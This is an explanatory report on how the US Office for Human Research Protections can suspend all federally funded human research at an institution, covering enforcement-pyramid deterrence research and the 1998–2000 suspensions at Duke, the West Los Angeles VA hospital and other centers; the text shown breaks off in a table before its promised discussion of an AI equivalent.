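# Federal suspensions of all human research at an institution, and what an AI equivalent would be

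## How the federal government can stop human research at a whole institution

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces the department's rules for research on people. It can send a university or hospital a single letter ordering it to halt nearly all the human research that HHS pays for, including studies in which nobody has found any fault. Such an order can stop thousands of studies, but these orders are rare. OHRP's predecessor issued one to Duke University Medical Center in 1999, and OHRP issued others to Johns Hopkins in 2001 and the New York State Psychiatric Institute in 2023.

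The practice raises the questions of whether such a blunt measure makes research safer and whether governments could use something like it on companies that develop artificial intelligence. The answers depend on how the order works, which is mostly through funding law and signed forms.

### Review boards and the Common Rule

Most federally supported research on people in the United States comes under the Common Rule, a set of regulations that 15 departments and agencies adopted in 1991, according to HHS's answers to questions about the system. Each agency has its own copy in the federal code. The HHS copy is 45 CFR 46, and its current text is in *Protection of Human Subjects* on eCFR, the government's online edition of the code. The appendix to OHRP's *Terms of the Federalwide Assurance for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2025) lists 21 departments and agencies that now follow the rule,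 including the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency. Some low-risk work is exempt, such as many anonymous surveys and comparisons of ordinary teaching methods.

Every covered study has a protocol, the written plan of what the researchers will do and to whom. An institutional review board (IRB) must approve the protocol before the researchers enroll anyone. The board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not help review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable relative to the expected benefits, that the selection of participants is fair, and that participants will give informed consent. The board can also require changes or reject the study. University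 officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not.

The board's work continues after approval. It must review riskier studies again at least once a year, and investigators need its agreement before they change a protocol, except to remove an immediate hazard. It must also keep minutes that show who attended, how they voted and why they asked for changes. These minutes are often the best evidence that a review took place. Federal officials have a right to inspect them, and can discover from the files alone that a board has stopped doing its job.

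Institutions must give each board enough staff for this work. Those employees often belong to a compliance office, which interprets government rules, applies them and documents that the institution followed them. Federal statisticians class IRB specialists as compliance officers, as HHS noted in a spring 2026 newsletter.

### Why one document controls every study

An assurance is an institution's written commitment to follow the regulations. It gives the government its hold over the whole institution, through four provisions:

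1. Under the Public Health Service Act, an institution that applies to HHS for money for human research must give the department an assurance.
2. Under section 46.103(a) of the Common Rule, federal departments may support covered research only at an institution that has given an assurance and, where the rule calls for it, has certified that an IRB approved the study. The certification must itself rest on an approved assurance.
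3. Under section 46.122, nobody may spend federal funds on human research that does not meet the rule.
4. Under section 46.103(c), the head of the department may "condition or restrict" the assurance.

An institution files one assurance, and all its covered studies depend on it. If OHRP restricts the assurance, every study within the restriction at once stops meeting a legal condition of its federal support, however carefully its investigators have worked. OHRP does not have to examine the studies one by one.

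Section 46.103(c) is a single sentence that lists no grounds, sets no standard of proof and gives no deadline by which the department must lift a restriction. The detail is in the agency's own procedures, which HHS last rewrote in January 2024. Under these procedures, a restriction can cover some or all of the human research that HHS conducts or supports at the institution. In rare circumstances it can extend to research that other departments support under the same assurance, unless those departments issue their own. OHRP can also let research continue with participants who are already enrolled, such as patients halfway through an experimental cancer treatment, if the investigator, the IRB, the institution and the sponsor judge that to be in the participants' best interests.

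OHRP does little checking before it approves an assurance. According to HHS, approval shows only that the institution has submitted the documents that make up the commitment, not that it complies. A senior official, usually the president, chancellor or chief executive, signs the assurance. On OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029*, the current version, the signatory acknowledges that false statements could invalidate the assurance. The institution must renew it every five years. OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form*, a statement written to justify the form's latest revision, reports 12,533 active assurances on February 27, 2025. With so many institutions, the system relies heavily on signed promises and on the government's power to act if an institution breaks one.

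### The older assurances and the older office

The academic centers whose research regulators stopped around 2000 held an earlier kind of assurance, the Multiple Project Assurance, which covered many studies at once. Small organizations usually had to file a separate Single Project Assurance for each HHS award. OHRP began to simplify the process within months of its creation in 2000, and the Federalwide Assurance later replaced both older forms. It is now the only kind OHRP accepts, and other departments can rely on it too.

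A recent change to the form reduces the range of studies a suspension can reach. For years, an American institution could tick a box to apply the Common Rule to all its nonexempt human research, whoever paid for it. This let OHRP oversee privately funded studies too. In March 2026, the office introduced a form without the box. Institutions may still hold private studies to the same standard under their own policies, but OHRP states that it will no longer oversee this research. State law may fill part of the gap. One person who commented on the change said it would affect which studies the human-research rules cover in Virginia.

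So the same letter can stop less research today than it once did. In 2001 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, described the suspension of a Multiple Project Assurance as effectively ending research that needed IRB review. That description would now be too broad for a university with many company-sponsored trials, unless the university chose to stop those trials itself.

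The enforcing office changed as well. Until 2000, enforcement was the job of the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. OPRR reported to the NIH director for extramural research, who oversaw grants to outside institutions. The Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) recounts that three background papers for a presidential bioethics commission criticized this arrangement because the ethics office was in effect subordinate to the office that gave out the money, and was badly placed to influence research by NIH's own scientists. The papers agreed that the ethics office should leave NIH but differed on whether it should also leave HHS.

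In June 1999, a month after the Duke order, a committee convened by the NIH director, Harold Varmus, recommended moving OPRR out of NIH to the level of the HHS secretary, with an outside advisory committee and more resources for enforcement. The secretary replaced OPRR with OHRP the following year. In letters sent in November and December 2000, OHRP found that studies in NIH's own research program had violated the regulations. OPRR, as part of NIH, would have had to send such letters to its own parent agency.

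### Four powers that people confuse

News reports use "shutdown" for several different government actions and for some that universities take themselves. These actions differ in who takes them, what that person or body controls, and whether they cover privately funded studies.

| Power | Who holds it | What it stops | Privately funded studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting or suspending an assurance | OHRP | Some or all HHS-supported human research at one institution, and rarely other departments' research there | Outside OHRP's reach under the 2026 form |
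| Clinical hold | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Some or all studies under one application to test a drug | Within reach |
| Suspending or ending support | The department that pays | Federal money for a project | Not affected |
| Suspending IRB approval | The IRB | A study that the board oversees | Within reach if the board reviews them |

A clinical hold is an order to a drug's sponsor, often a company, and it applies at every site in the affected studies. Unlike the sentence on assurances, the FDA's rules give specific grounds. According to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, these include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the danger. Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, the agency first tries to settle the problem with the sponsor. It can impose the hold by telephone, but it must explain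 the reasons in writing within 30 days. No new patients may start the drug, and those already taking it are expected to stop unless the FDA permits them to continue for their own safety. Once the sponsor has answered every point, the agency has 30 days to decide whether the answer is good enough.

The FDA also has a power closer to OHRP's, which is to disqualify an IRB or the institution behind it. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Disqualification of an IRB or an institution*, the FDA will refuse permits for new clinical studies at a disqualified institution, and it may disregard data from studies there when a company applies to sell a product. This applies to privately funded studies too. Within a year of the Duke order, the FDA and OPRR between them halted some or all clinical research at seven other centers, by the Institute of Medicine's count. The two agencies used different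 legal tools, so accounts of the period around 2000 need careful reading.

Under section 46.123 of the Common Rule, a department that funds research may suspend or end its support for a project when it finds that the institution has "materially failed to comply". But a funder can also cut off a study for reasons unrelated to how researchers treat participants. The EDU Ledger's *NIH Funding Cuts Halt Alzheimer's Research, Threaten Trust in Black Communities* (2026) reported that federal funding cuts halted Alzheimer's research involving Black communities. Vergano (2026), in *Proposed White House regulations could kill 5,000 clinical trials, analysis finds*, described proposed rules that would give political appointees the final say over research grants. Participants may find it hard to tell such a stoppage from a safety order, but the two differ in law. An investigator who loses a grant this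 way has no violation to correct and may look for another sponsor to continue the work.

An IRB can suspend or terminate its approval of a study when investigators don't follow the board's requirements, or when the study has been associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. The board must promptly report its reasons to the investigator, the institution and the federal department. This power, the most local of the four, depends on a functioning board, and OHRP orders against whole institutions often rest on a finding that the board isn't functioning.

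### From an inquiry to a suspension

OHRP usually moves toward a restriction in stages. It may learn of a possible violation from a participant, a relative, a member of the research team or a published paper. If it has jurisdiction and decides to investigate, it sends the institution a letter describing the allegation. It asks the institution to conduct its own investigation, send records by a set date and, if it finds a violation, propose how to fix it. OHRP may then send more letters, conduct interviews and visit the site until it has enough information to decide. It issues its findings in a determination letter and posts the letter on its website with any unresolved matters blacked out.

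Most of the negotiation is over the corrective action plan, the list of fixes that the institution must offer and OHRP must accept. OHRP closes the case if the plan deals adequately with each finding, and can demand more if it does not. It can also attach conditions to the assurance, such as an outside monitor, or restrict it so that studies must stop until the institution has met stated conditions. An order that "restricts" an assurance may suspend every HHS-supported study at the institution, so any order that stops nearly all of an institution's studies counts here as an institution-wide suspension, whether it is called a restriction or a suspension. OHRP can also recommend that HHS officials debar an institution or an investigator, which cuts off funding from every federal agency.

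The office need not take every step. If allegations suggest that participants are in danger, HHS procedures provide for an immediate suspension of research at the inquiry stage, before any determination. An institution can ask OHRP's director to reconsider a finding.

OHRP has few formal cases compared with the number of problems reported to it, so an ordinary reported problem is unlikely to lead to a suspension. OHRP's *DCO Activity Data* lists 967 incident reports from institutions and 128 complaints about human research in fiscal year 2025. Active cases fell from 10 in the first quarter to 2 in the last. The gap does not prove neglect, because institutions must report certain problems whenever they arise, some reports are follow-ups to earlier ones, and many include a remedy that OHRP can accept without opening a case. The office also settles some matters informally, without publishing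 a letter.

Scholars of regulation call this arrangement an enforcement pyramid. Regulators use persuasion most, penalties less, and least of all the power to stop an organization's work, which is called the apex sanction. Suspending a research institution's assurance comes close to an apex sanction if the institution depends on federal money.

OHRP judges whether an institution complies with the regulations, so a death is neither necessary nor sufficient for an institution-wide suspension. An institution can fail badly at compliance before anyone is harmed. By 2001, OPRR and OHRP had taken action against the assurances of nearly a dozen academic institutions. The Institute of Medicine traced those sanctions to weaknesses in the institutions' systems, including the membership and training of boards, their initial and later reviews of protocols, and the way researchers obtained consent. The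 Duke order was one of these actions, and no death triggered it.

A death does not by itself show that anyone broke a rule. People in trials of treatments for fatal diseases sometimes die of the disease or from a risk that the consent form disclosed. The Common Rule makes unexpected serious harm a ground for stopping research only in its section on an IRB's power over studies it has approved. Even when a death exposes a violation, OHRP can accept corrections to one study and let the institution's other research continue. Johns Hopkins and the New York State Psychiatric Institute each had a participant die before OHRP suspended their research, but OHRP still had to decide whether the failure extended beyond the study in which the death occurred.

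## Why a rare sanction might strengthen an internal office: theory and tests in other industries

OHRP suspends research at very few institutions. If suspensions make research safer in general, most of the benefit must come from institutions it never suspends, where university leaders hear about a suspension elsewhere and strengthen their own compliance offices. Scholars call this general deterrence, as distinct from specific deterrence, which is the effect on the punished organization.

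General deterrence is not automatic. A university president might read about a shutdown at a rival, decide the rival was careless, and do nothing. But there are theoretical reasons to expect a stronger response, and researchers have tested some of them in industries where regulators punish companies often enough to measure the effects.

### The case for a large power that regulators seldom use

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) addresses an old dispute over whether companies obey the law only under threat or whether regulators get further by persuasion. Braithwaite had interviewed managers and watched inspectors at work in nursing homes, coal mines and other businesses, and he thought each view was right about some people, and often about the same person at different times. Managers who care only about money take advantage of a regulator that only persuades, while punishment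 as a first resort offends managers who want to do the right thing. A mine inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will also spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

Ayres and Braithwaite recommended a strategy that game theorists call tit for tat. The regulator starts by cooperating, punishes a company that cheats, and cooperates again once the company complies. A company that cares only about profit then does better by complying, and a conscientious company is rarely punished. The strategy depends on repeated dealings, because a purely profit-seeking company that will deal with the regulator only once has no reason to comply. Research universities meet this condition because they need federal money every year.

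In Ayres and Braithwaite's example of an enforcement pyramid, the regulator tries persuasion, then a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the license to operate and finally permanent loss of the license. A company that resists at one step can expect a harsher one, so it gains little by stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore predicted that the more severe the top step is, the more disputes regulators will settle by persuasion. By this theory, the power to suspend an assurance should make universities more cooperative about ordinary letters, even in years when OHRP suspends none.

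Ayres and Braithwaite had only weak evidence for this prediction. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulators found a group with enormous powers, such as the power to close a broadcaster or stop production on an oil rig. These agencies almost never used those powers and hardly ever prosecuted anyone, but much the same would be true of agencies too timid to punish anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite called them "benign big guns" and acknowledged that the data could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals.

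Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that regulators should keep the threat in the background. In one of their examples, a man filling in his tax return thinks of cheating, then of trouble with the tax office, and then remembers that he is an honest taxpayer. He never works out the odds of an audit. If an auditor later treats him as a cheat, he resists. They connect this with psychological experiments in which children and students internalized a value less when they believed they had acted for a reward or to avoid a punishment. So a regulator that threatened suspension at every visit might get quick compliance but lose the goodwill it relies on between visits.

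### Four routes from a suspension to a stronger office

Ayres and Braithwaite wrote mainly about whether a company obeys the rules. A company's obedience and the size of its compliance office can each increase without the other. A suspension could strengthen the office in at least four ways.

The most obvious is fear of loss. Leaders who think they might lose their research income spend money to reduce the risk.

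A suspension might also give compliance staff bargaining power, because those who have long asked for changes can point to it and ask again. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that regulators achieve more by backing the law-abiding people inside a company than by punishing it directly. A nursing home administrator said of inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." Mine safety directors took inspectors aside and asked them to insist on repairs that head office had refused to pay for. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite evidence that corporate safety departments exaggerate the regulator's power to win themselves authority and resources, so the threat can help compliance staff even when they overstate it.

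A suspension could also strengthen internal offices at other universities by giving them information, even if it caused no fear. The suspension letter lists the faults that the regulator looked for and found, so a compliance director elsewhere can read it and check, for example, whether the local board keeps proper minutes. Offices would learn almost as much if OHRP published its findings and stopped no research.

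Finally, leaders may approve spending in a crisis that they had previously refused. A suspended institution also has to satisfy OHRP before research can restart, so it may be hiring new staff only because OHRP insisted on it.

| Route | What to expect at a suspended institution | What to expect at other institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of loss | Spending rises most after a long or costly suspension, and may slip back as memories fade | Spending rises most where leaders depend on federal money and think they run a similar risk |
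| Bargaining power | Compliance staff gain rank and the authority to stop studies | Staff win arguments by citing the case, but only where an office already exists |
| Information | Repairs match the faults in OHRP's letter | Institutions repair the same faults and leave the rest of their programs alone |
| Money from leaders | Budgets and hiring jump while research is still suspended | Budgets rise only where leaders choose to pay before OHRP asks |

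The routes will overlap in practice, but they don't all produce the same kind of office. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that heavy punishment encourages a narrow legalism, in which everyone concentrates on simple, visible violations and neglects the underlying problems. An office that grows by fixing the faults listed in another university's letter could end up keeping perfect minutes while its reviews remain poor. An office whose director has gained the authority to stop a study is more likely to protect participants.

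### What a suspension costs in expectation

A worked illustration shows how much fear a suspension should cause in a leader who thinks only about money. The figures are invented. A medical center does $300 million of human research a year, spread evenly over the year. Its leaders believe that they have a 1% chance each year of a suspension, which would cost them all research income for as long as it lasted. The expected yearly loss is the chance of a suspension, times annual research income, times the share of the year lost:

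- Four lost days: 1% × $300 million × 4/365, or about $33,000.
- 567 lost days: 1% × $300 million × 567/365, or about $4.7 million.

These durations roughly match the suspensions at Johns Hopkins and the New York State Psychiatric Institute. OHRP has the same power in both cases, and the same assumed chance of using it, but the expected loss differs by a factor of about 140. Compliance spending is worth only the expected loss it prevents. If a bigger office halved the chance of a suspension, it would save about $2.3 million a year in the long case but only about $16,500 in the short one, which would not justify one full-time salary.

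Damage to reputation changes this result. Suppose even a four-day suspension drives away enough sponsors and patients to cost the center 5% of its research income for the next five years. That adds $75 million to the cost of a suspension, more than 20 times the loss from the four days, and raises the expected annual cost by $750,000.

The perceived probability of a suspension matters just as much, and leaders have little to base it on. If OHRP suspended one of the roughly 12,500 active assurances at random each year, each institution's annual risk would be about 0.008%, and the center's expected loss from even a 567-day suspension would be only about $37,000 a year. A large medical center surely runs a higher risk than a clinic with one study, but nobody knows how much higher. If a famous case raised a president's guess from 0.008% to 1%, the loss that president expects would grow 125-fold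 without any change in the law.

So the mere existence of the power explains little, since federal officials could restrict assurances long before most university presidents had thought about it. The calculation is also crude. It overstates the loss if researchers can finish delayed studies later or if OHRP lets enrolled patients continue, and it leaves out lawsuits and the salaries of idle staff. It also assumes that leaders make such calculations, which is doubtful.

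### Do companies react when a regulator punishes someone else?

The most direct test comes from water pollution. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills under 23 regulatory authorities, using records from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their own discharges every month, so violations appeared in the data whether or not an inspector came. Regulators imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000, for excess discharges and issued 44 formal orders and notices without fines.

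Shimshack and Ward estimated how much a fine on one mill changed the chance of a violation at all mills in the same state, adjusting for season, plant size, past inspections and other factors. One fine cut the statewide chance of a violation by about 64% in the following year. The estimated reduction for the year after that was 27%, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The fined mill improved hardly more than the other mills in the state. Orders and notices without fines had no detectable effect.

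Regulators tend to punish after a bad spell, so violations might have fallen anyway. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because unusually bad spells at a mill faded within about three months, while fines came more than five months after the violation on average. The mills could also have lied in their reports, but Shimshack and Ward found no sign that reported violations rose when an inspector was present. A more serious limit is that the evidence comes from only 24 fines by eight authorities. Only about 2% of mills initially broke their limits in an average month, so even a proportionally large reduction is small in absolute terms.

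The result is more surprising because the fines were so small. Averaged over all mills and years, they came to about $590 per mill per year, too little to justify overhauling a plant. Shimshack and Ward suggest that a fine also brings bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator, and that each fine led other mills to revise their view of how willing the regulator was to punish. This fits the illustration above, where most of the effect came from reputation and perceived probability. The result doesn't show whether the likelihood of a penalty matters more than its size. *Certainty of Punishment*, a later study of environmental compliance, notes that Shimshack and Ward estimated the two separately and did not formally compare them.

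A study of workplace safety has a cleaner design. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers that broke its rules. It issued them for fines of at least $40,000 and sent them to local media and trade publications, according to *Regulation by Shaming*, a Safety+Health magazine report on the research. Johnson (2020), also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, used that cutoff. A workplace with a $41,000 fine has probably broken the rules about as badly as one with a $39,000 fine, but only the larger fine leads to a press release. If other employers improve more after the larger fine, publicity is the likely reason.

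Employers did improve their compliance after OSHA's press releases, and their workers had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to raise compliance as much as a single press release did. In 1992, Ayres and Braithwaite had singled out OSHA as an agency that imposed petty fines with no large threat behind them. The press releases worked without increasing the threat of closure. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. An American Economic Association article on the research raises the possibility that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers will reduce the effect.

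Both studies inferred what managers were thinking from what companies did. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, asked managers directly. They chose eight serious penalties that the Environmental Protection Agency had announced in 2000 and telephoned the person responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and areas. Only 42% recognized the chosen case from their own industry, though 89% could remember a fine against some other company. Most of those who guessed the size of the fine in the chosen case put it at about a tenth of the actual amount.

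Even so, 63% said that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. The most common response was to review existing programs, which 57% had done, and 32% had installed new equipment. Thornton and colleagues concluded that for most firms the news acts as a reminder to check that their procedures still work. It also reassures them that competitors who cheat will not get away with it. This matters because many people obey only if others do. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and 75% would comply as long as the government caught the 5%.

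Among the measures of perceived risk, only the belief that penalties can close a plant, which is the closest to a suspension, was associated with having taken action. Expecting a large fine or expecting to get caught was not. But without the electroplating firms in the sample, the result was no longer statistically significant. In a single interview, respondents also reported both what they believed at the time and whether they had *ever* acted, so the survey cannot show that the belief came before the action.

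The same researchers interviewed managers at 34 electroplating and chemical companies at greater length. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004) reports that 60% of the electroplaters, which were mostly small companies, saw only two choices, to comply or to close. Large chemical companies worried much more about publicity than about fines. Few managers in either industry traced a particular improvement to a penalty against another company. Many thought the punished company was too different from their own, or dismissed its managers as "bad guys". An employee at one electroplating company gave some direct support for the bargaining route, answering "Fear basically" when asked how the owner had agreed to spend money on environmental protection.

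The interviews and the statistics conflict less than they seem to. Managers may barely remember other companies' penalties and still cut their violations by two-thirds, because violations at a paper mill depend partly on maintenance and attentiveness. A manager who hears of a fine and has someone check the treatment system may prevent a violation without feeling any new fear or remembering the case a year later. If that is the main mechanism, news of penalties has to come often enough to keep reminding people, and severity matters less than Ayres and Braithwaite supposed.

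### A threat too costly to carry out

The main objection to relying on a drastic sanction is that institutions won't believe the regulator will use it. Suspending an assurance interrupts the work of investigators who did nothing wrong and can delay treatment for patients. An institution's president who thinks OHRP would never accept those harms can ignore the power.

Ayres and Braithwaite accept this objection and build it into their theory. They write that a regulator whose only sanction is taking a television station off the air can use it against only the most extraordinary offenses, so its ordinary demands carry little weight. A harsher law can therefore lead to weaker enforcement. They make the same point about criminal courts, where juries that think death is too severe a sentence for rape will not convict rapists.

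They reply that a regulator needs milder steps as well as the most severe one. It can then answer each refusal with a step it is plainly willing to take, and the company cannot tell where the process will end. They add that an agency's famous victory over a powerful organization can change what a whole industry believes. The same publicity can do damage if the agency loses in court or gives in to political pressure the first time it tries.

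OHRP's powers fit this reply fairly well, since outside monitors and partial restrictions fill the gap between a letter and a full suspension. Letting enrolled patients continue also reduces the harm a full suspension would do, which makes the threat more believable. But the middle steps may be weak. A required monitor resembles the formal orders that had no detectable effect on the paper mills, although Shimshack and Ward had only 44 such orders to study and could have missed a small effect. A partial restriction is more like a fine, because it takes money away.

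The reply also depends on the regulator acting from time to time. Federal agencies halted research at seven other centers in the year after the Duke order, so an institution's president who saw this had good reason to think the next letter could be serious. A president would have much less reason to think so if OHRP had not used the power for twenty years, whatever the regulations allowed.

### How far the results carry over to universities

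The pollution and safety studies give good reason to think that punishing one organization can change the conduct of others, even when the penalty is small. Some features of universities should make the effect stronger. Leading medical centers, like the large chemical companies, have reputations to protect. Many managers in the industries studied also explained away penalties by dismissing the punished company as a marginal operator that flouted the law, which is hard to do with Duke or Johns Hopkins.

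But neither statistical study tested a shutdown. The mills were fined and the employers received bad publicity, often enough that there was regular news of these penalties. The 64% fall after a fine doesn't show that a suspension would do more, or that its effect would last for the many years that may pass before the next one. Neither study measured whether internal offices became stronger, either. A mill can cut its discharges by repairing a pump, without any change to its compliance office, and a university can hire ten compliance officers without making participants safer.

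Universities also lack the comparison groups that made those studies possible. Shimshack and Ward could compare the years after a fine in one state with other years and with other states, because each mill answered to its own regulator. OHRP oversees the whole country, so an order against one university is a warning to all the others at once. Johnson relied on a fixed dollar cutoff, but OHRP has no such threshold for suspending an assurance.

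A researcher could still compare institutions that depend heavily on HHS money with those that do not, before and after a suspension elsewhere. If fear of loss drives the growth of compliance offices, the dependent institutions should add staff faster. If information drives it, changes should closely follow OHRP's published findings, including those in letters that did not stop any research.

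## Agency and press records of the suspensions of 1998 to 2000

Before 1998, OPRR hardly ever stopped an institution's research. Between 1998 and January 2000 it acted against Duke and at least five other institutions, close enough together for university leaders to notice a pattern. This period is the closest there is to a test of whether acting against some universities deters violations at others. Letters, audits and newspaper reports from those years establish the order of events and the reasons officials gave, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the orders made anyone safer.

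### The inspector general's warning

In June 1998 the HHS Office of Inspector General warned in *Institutional Review Boards* that the effectiveness of IRBs was "in jeopardy". Its staff had gathered information from about 75 boards, visited six academic health centers and sat in on board meetings. They concluded that boards reviewed too many studies too quickly, seldom checked on a study after approving it, and gave their members little training. OPRR spent nearly all its effort on approving assurances.

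The watchdog cited its earlier inquiry into trials of four medical devices, which had found lapses in IRB oversight in every case, but it did not claim that researchers were harming large numbers of people. In one case, researchers implanted a device in three times as many people as the protocol allowed. In another, a study continued for six weeks after the IRB had suspended it. The advocacy group Public Citizen was more alarmed. Its *Thousands of Human Experimental Subjects at Risk* (1998) declared on June 11, the day a congressional hearing received the findings, that the health and safety of thousands of participants were in jeopardy.

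OPRR's on-site investigations then became about six times as frequent. Under its director, Gary Ellis, the office investigated one institution on site between April 1997 and May 1998 and ten between June 1998 and March 2000, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000). OPRR also examined documents from more than 140 other institutions and made seven institutions suspend some or all of their federally funded research.

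The inspector general's office took some credit for the extra enforcement, describing it as a response to its 1998 warning. The timing supports that, but some of the cases were already under way, including one that dated from 1993. Michael Carome, who ran OPRR's compliance branch, denied in May 1999 that the agency had changed its approach at all, but his denial is hard to reconcile with the enforcement numbers.

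The crackdown also differed from what the inspector general had recommended. The 1998 proposals included dropping procedural rules of doubtful value and judging boards by how well they protected people. One of those rules required boards to review complete federal grant applications before anyone knew whether the government would fund them. OPRR kept enforcing the existing rules, and the rule on grant applications was a prominent part of its case against Duke.

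### Duke

OPRR visited Duke University Medical Center on December 15 and 16, 1998. It had picked Duke at random, although most of its visits followed a complaint. The Cancer Letter's *NIH Orders Duke Medical Center To Stop Enrollment In Human Research Studies* (1999) describes what followed, using OPRR letters that the newsletter obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Five OPRR employees and four consultants interviewed officials, board members and 15 researchers. They read more than 50 protocols and the minutes of eight board meetings.

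Carome's letter of December 18 listed 22 deficiencies or concerns. Duke had a single IRB for the whole medical center, and OPRR thought it might have too much work. The board needed a full-time administrator and more staff. The director and assistant director of the grants office were alternate voting members, an apparent conflict of interest. OPRR told Duke to audit the board's records, draw up a training plan and report every quarter. It also ordered Duke to immediately stop enrolling people in any study whose IRB file lacked the grant application, or whose application and protocol did not match.

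Duke replied on February 1, 1999. It had suspended enrollment in 11 projects, five of which were still suspended. Three days later OPRR rejected the corrective action plan as incomplete, partly because Duke had done nothing about the board's workload. Duke sent further reports on March 1 and April 1. OPRR judged those inadequate too, and on May 10 it suspended the assurance.

By then Duke had "defined" two boards on paper, but it did not expect to finish recruiting and training the new members until July or August. It had not hired a full-time administrator. Duke had told OPRR that the two grants officials no longer voted, but OPRR found that they had voted at three meetings in January and February. OPRR ruled that those meetings had lacked a quorum, which made their decisions invalid. The minutes did not show that the board had made the findings that federal rules require before research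 on children. Some consent forms included a statement that participants were giving up ownership of their DNA, which OPRR thought could breach a federal ban on making people waive their rights.

Duke called these problems administrative, which describes the attendance lists better than the consent forms or the missing findings about children. But nobody identified a participant injured by the failures, and no death preceded the order. OPRR said it acted in May because of delay. Carome wrote that the lack of progress since December "suggests a failure of leadership" in Duke's system for protecting participants.

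Press accounts said the order had stopped about 2,000 studies. Duke Health's *Duke Medical Center Acts to Strengthen Procedures for Human Subject Studies* says that Duke had to stop enrolling new people in federally supported research, and that people already enrolled could continue only where that was in their best interests. Duke then chose to stop new enrollment in privately funded research as well. The Cancer Letter gives 2,000 as the total number of human studies at Duke, so the press figure seems to include many that OPRR's order did not cover.

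The suspension disrupted treatment for some patients. James Jollis, a cardiologist, told the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle (1999), that he had sent home a patient with chest pain on the first day of therapy. Henry Friedman, a pediatrics professor working at the cancer center, said some desperate patients had no treatment available outside a trial.

Duke assembled a 12-member task force, which met OPRR officials in Maryland on May 13. The medical center submitted a revised plan late that afternoon. OPRR reinstated the assurance the next day for all federally supported human research, according to Duke Health's *Duke Medical Center to Resume Research Studies* (1999). Duke had to create a second IRB by June 1 and send quarterly progress reports. It also agreed to improve training, add community and minority members to its boards, and re-review the studies approved at several of that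 year's meetings.

OPRR lifted the suspension in return for an acceptable plan, before Duke had carried it out. Still, the four-day suspension brought the second board forward from July or August to the start of June, after five months of letters had failed to do so. Ralph Snyderman, Duke's chancellor for health affairs, conceded afterwards that "we should have done it faster". Redford Williams, a Duke researcher who had turned away a volunteer, wished that OPRR had issued an ultimatum first. OPRR had already tried persuasion and a partial restriction, which are lower levels of the enforcement pyramid, but Duke acted quickly only after the full suspension at the top.

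Snyderman and the dean of medicine, Edward Holmes, soon used the experience to argue against the rules. Duke Health's *Federal Oversight of Clinical Trials Needs to be Simplified to Increase Effectiveness* summarizes their January 2000 article in *Science*. Duke's board had examined 400 protocols in 1974 and was now handling about 2,200 a year. Fewer than a third of grant applications won funding, so in their view the board wasted its time reading the rest. They had an interest in lighter oversight, but the inspector general had already agreed with them on this point.

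### The other institutions

Duke was not the first major academic research institution to receive such a suspension, although the Duke Chronicle said it was. The Cancer Letter reported that OPRR had taken similar action in 1998 against Rush-Presbyterian-St. Luke's Medical Center in Chicago, and Black's *Research and Human Subjects* includes Rush among the suspended institutions named by OHRP.

The hospital with the longest record of warnings was the veterans' hospital in West Los Angeles. J. Thomas Puglisi, a senior OPRR official, told Congress in *Testimony on Suspension of Medical Research* (1999) that OPRR received a complaint in 1993 about how researchers there obtained consent from people with schizophrenia. Many of the consent forms omitted risks and alternative treatments. In 1994 OPRR required a special board to monitor the safety of some psychiatric studies. A site visit in January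 1995 found further faults in the IRB, and in 1997 the hospital sent none of the required progress reports. When OPRR read the minutes of nine meetings from mid-1998, it found that the IRB had approved research without a valid quorum at seven of them. The safety monitoring board still had no final procedures.

OPRR withdrew the assurance on March 22, 1999, and barred new enrollment in HHS-supported studies, with rare exceptions. The under secretary for health at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the hospital, responded to the withdrawal by suspending the entire research program, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Financial and Administrative Controls in the Research Program* (2000). VA officials told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that they had no evidence of harm to people or animals and called the measure "preemptive".

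Early counts of the suspended studies were unreliable. In Rayl's *Research Suspended at Los Angeles VA Center*, a spokeswoman estimated that about 1,200 protocols had stopped. Rayl's later article, *Research Slowly Resuming at L.A. VA Center*, put the total at 352 human studies and 322 laboratory and animal studies.

Most of the dates for the remaining cases come from *VA Research* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Two House subcommittees had asked GAO to examine how well the VA protected veterans in research, a concern that the West Los Angeles suspension had brought to national attention. The report also covers the sanctions against universities whose boards reviewed studies at VA hospitals. The table also uses the University of Illinois Board of Trustees' minutes, *Meeting of the Board of Trustees* (1999), VCU News' *OHRP lifts restrictions on human subjects research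 at VCU* (2000) and, for Tulsa, a timeline from the Society of Corporate Compliance and Ethics.

| Institution | Date and agency | Trigger | Scope | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush-Presbyterian-St. Luke's, Chicago | 1998, OPRR | Unclear | Human research, including new enrollment | Unclear |
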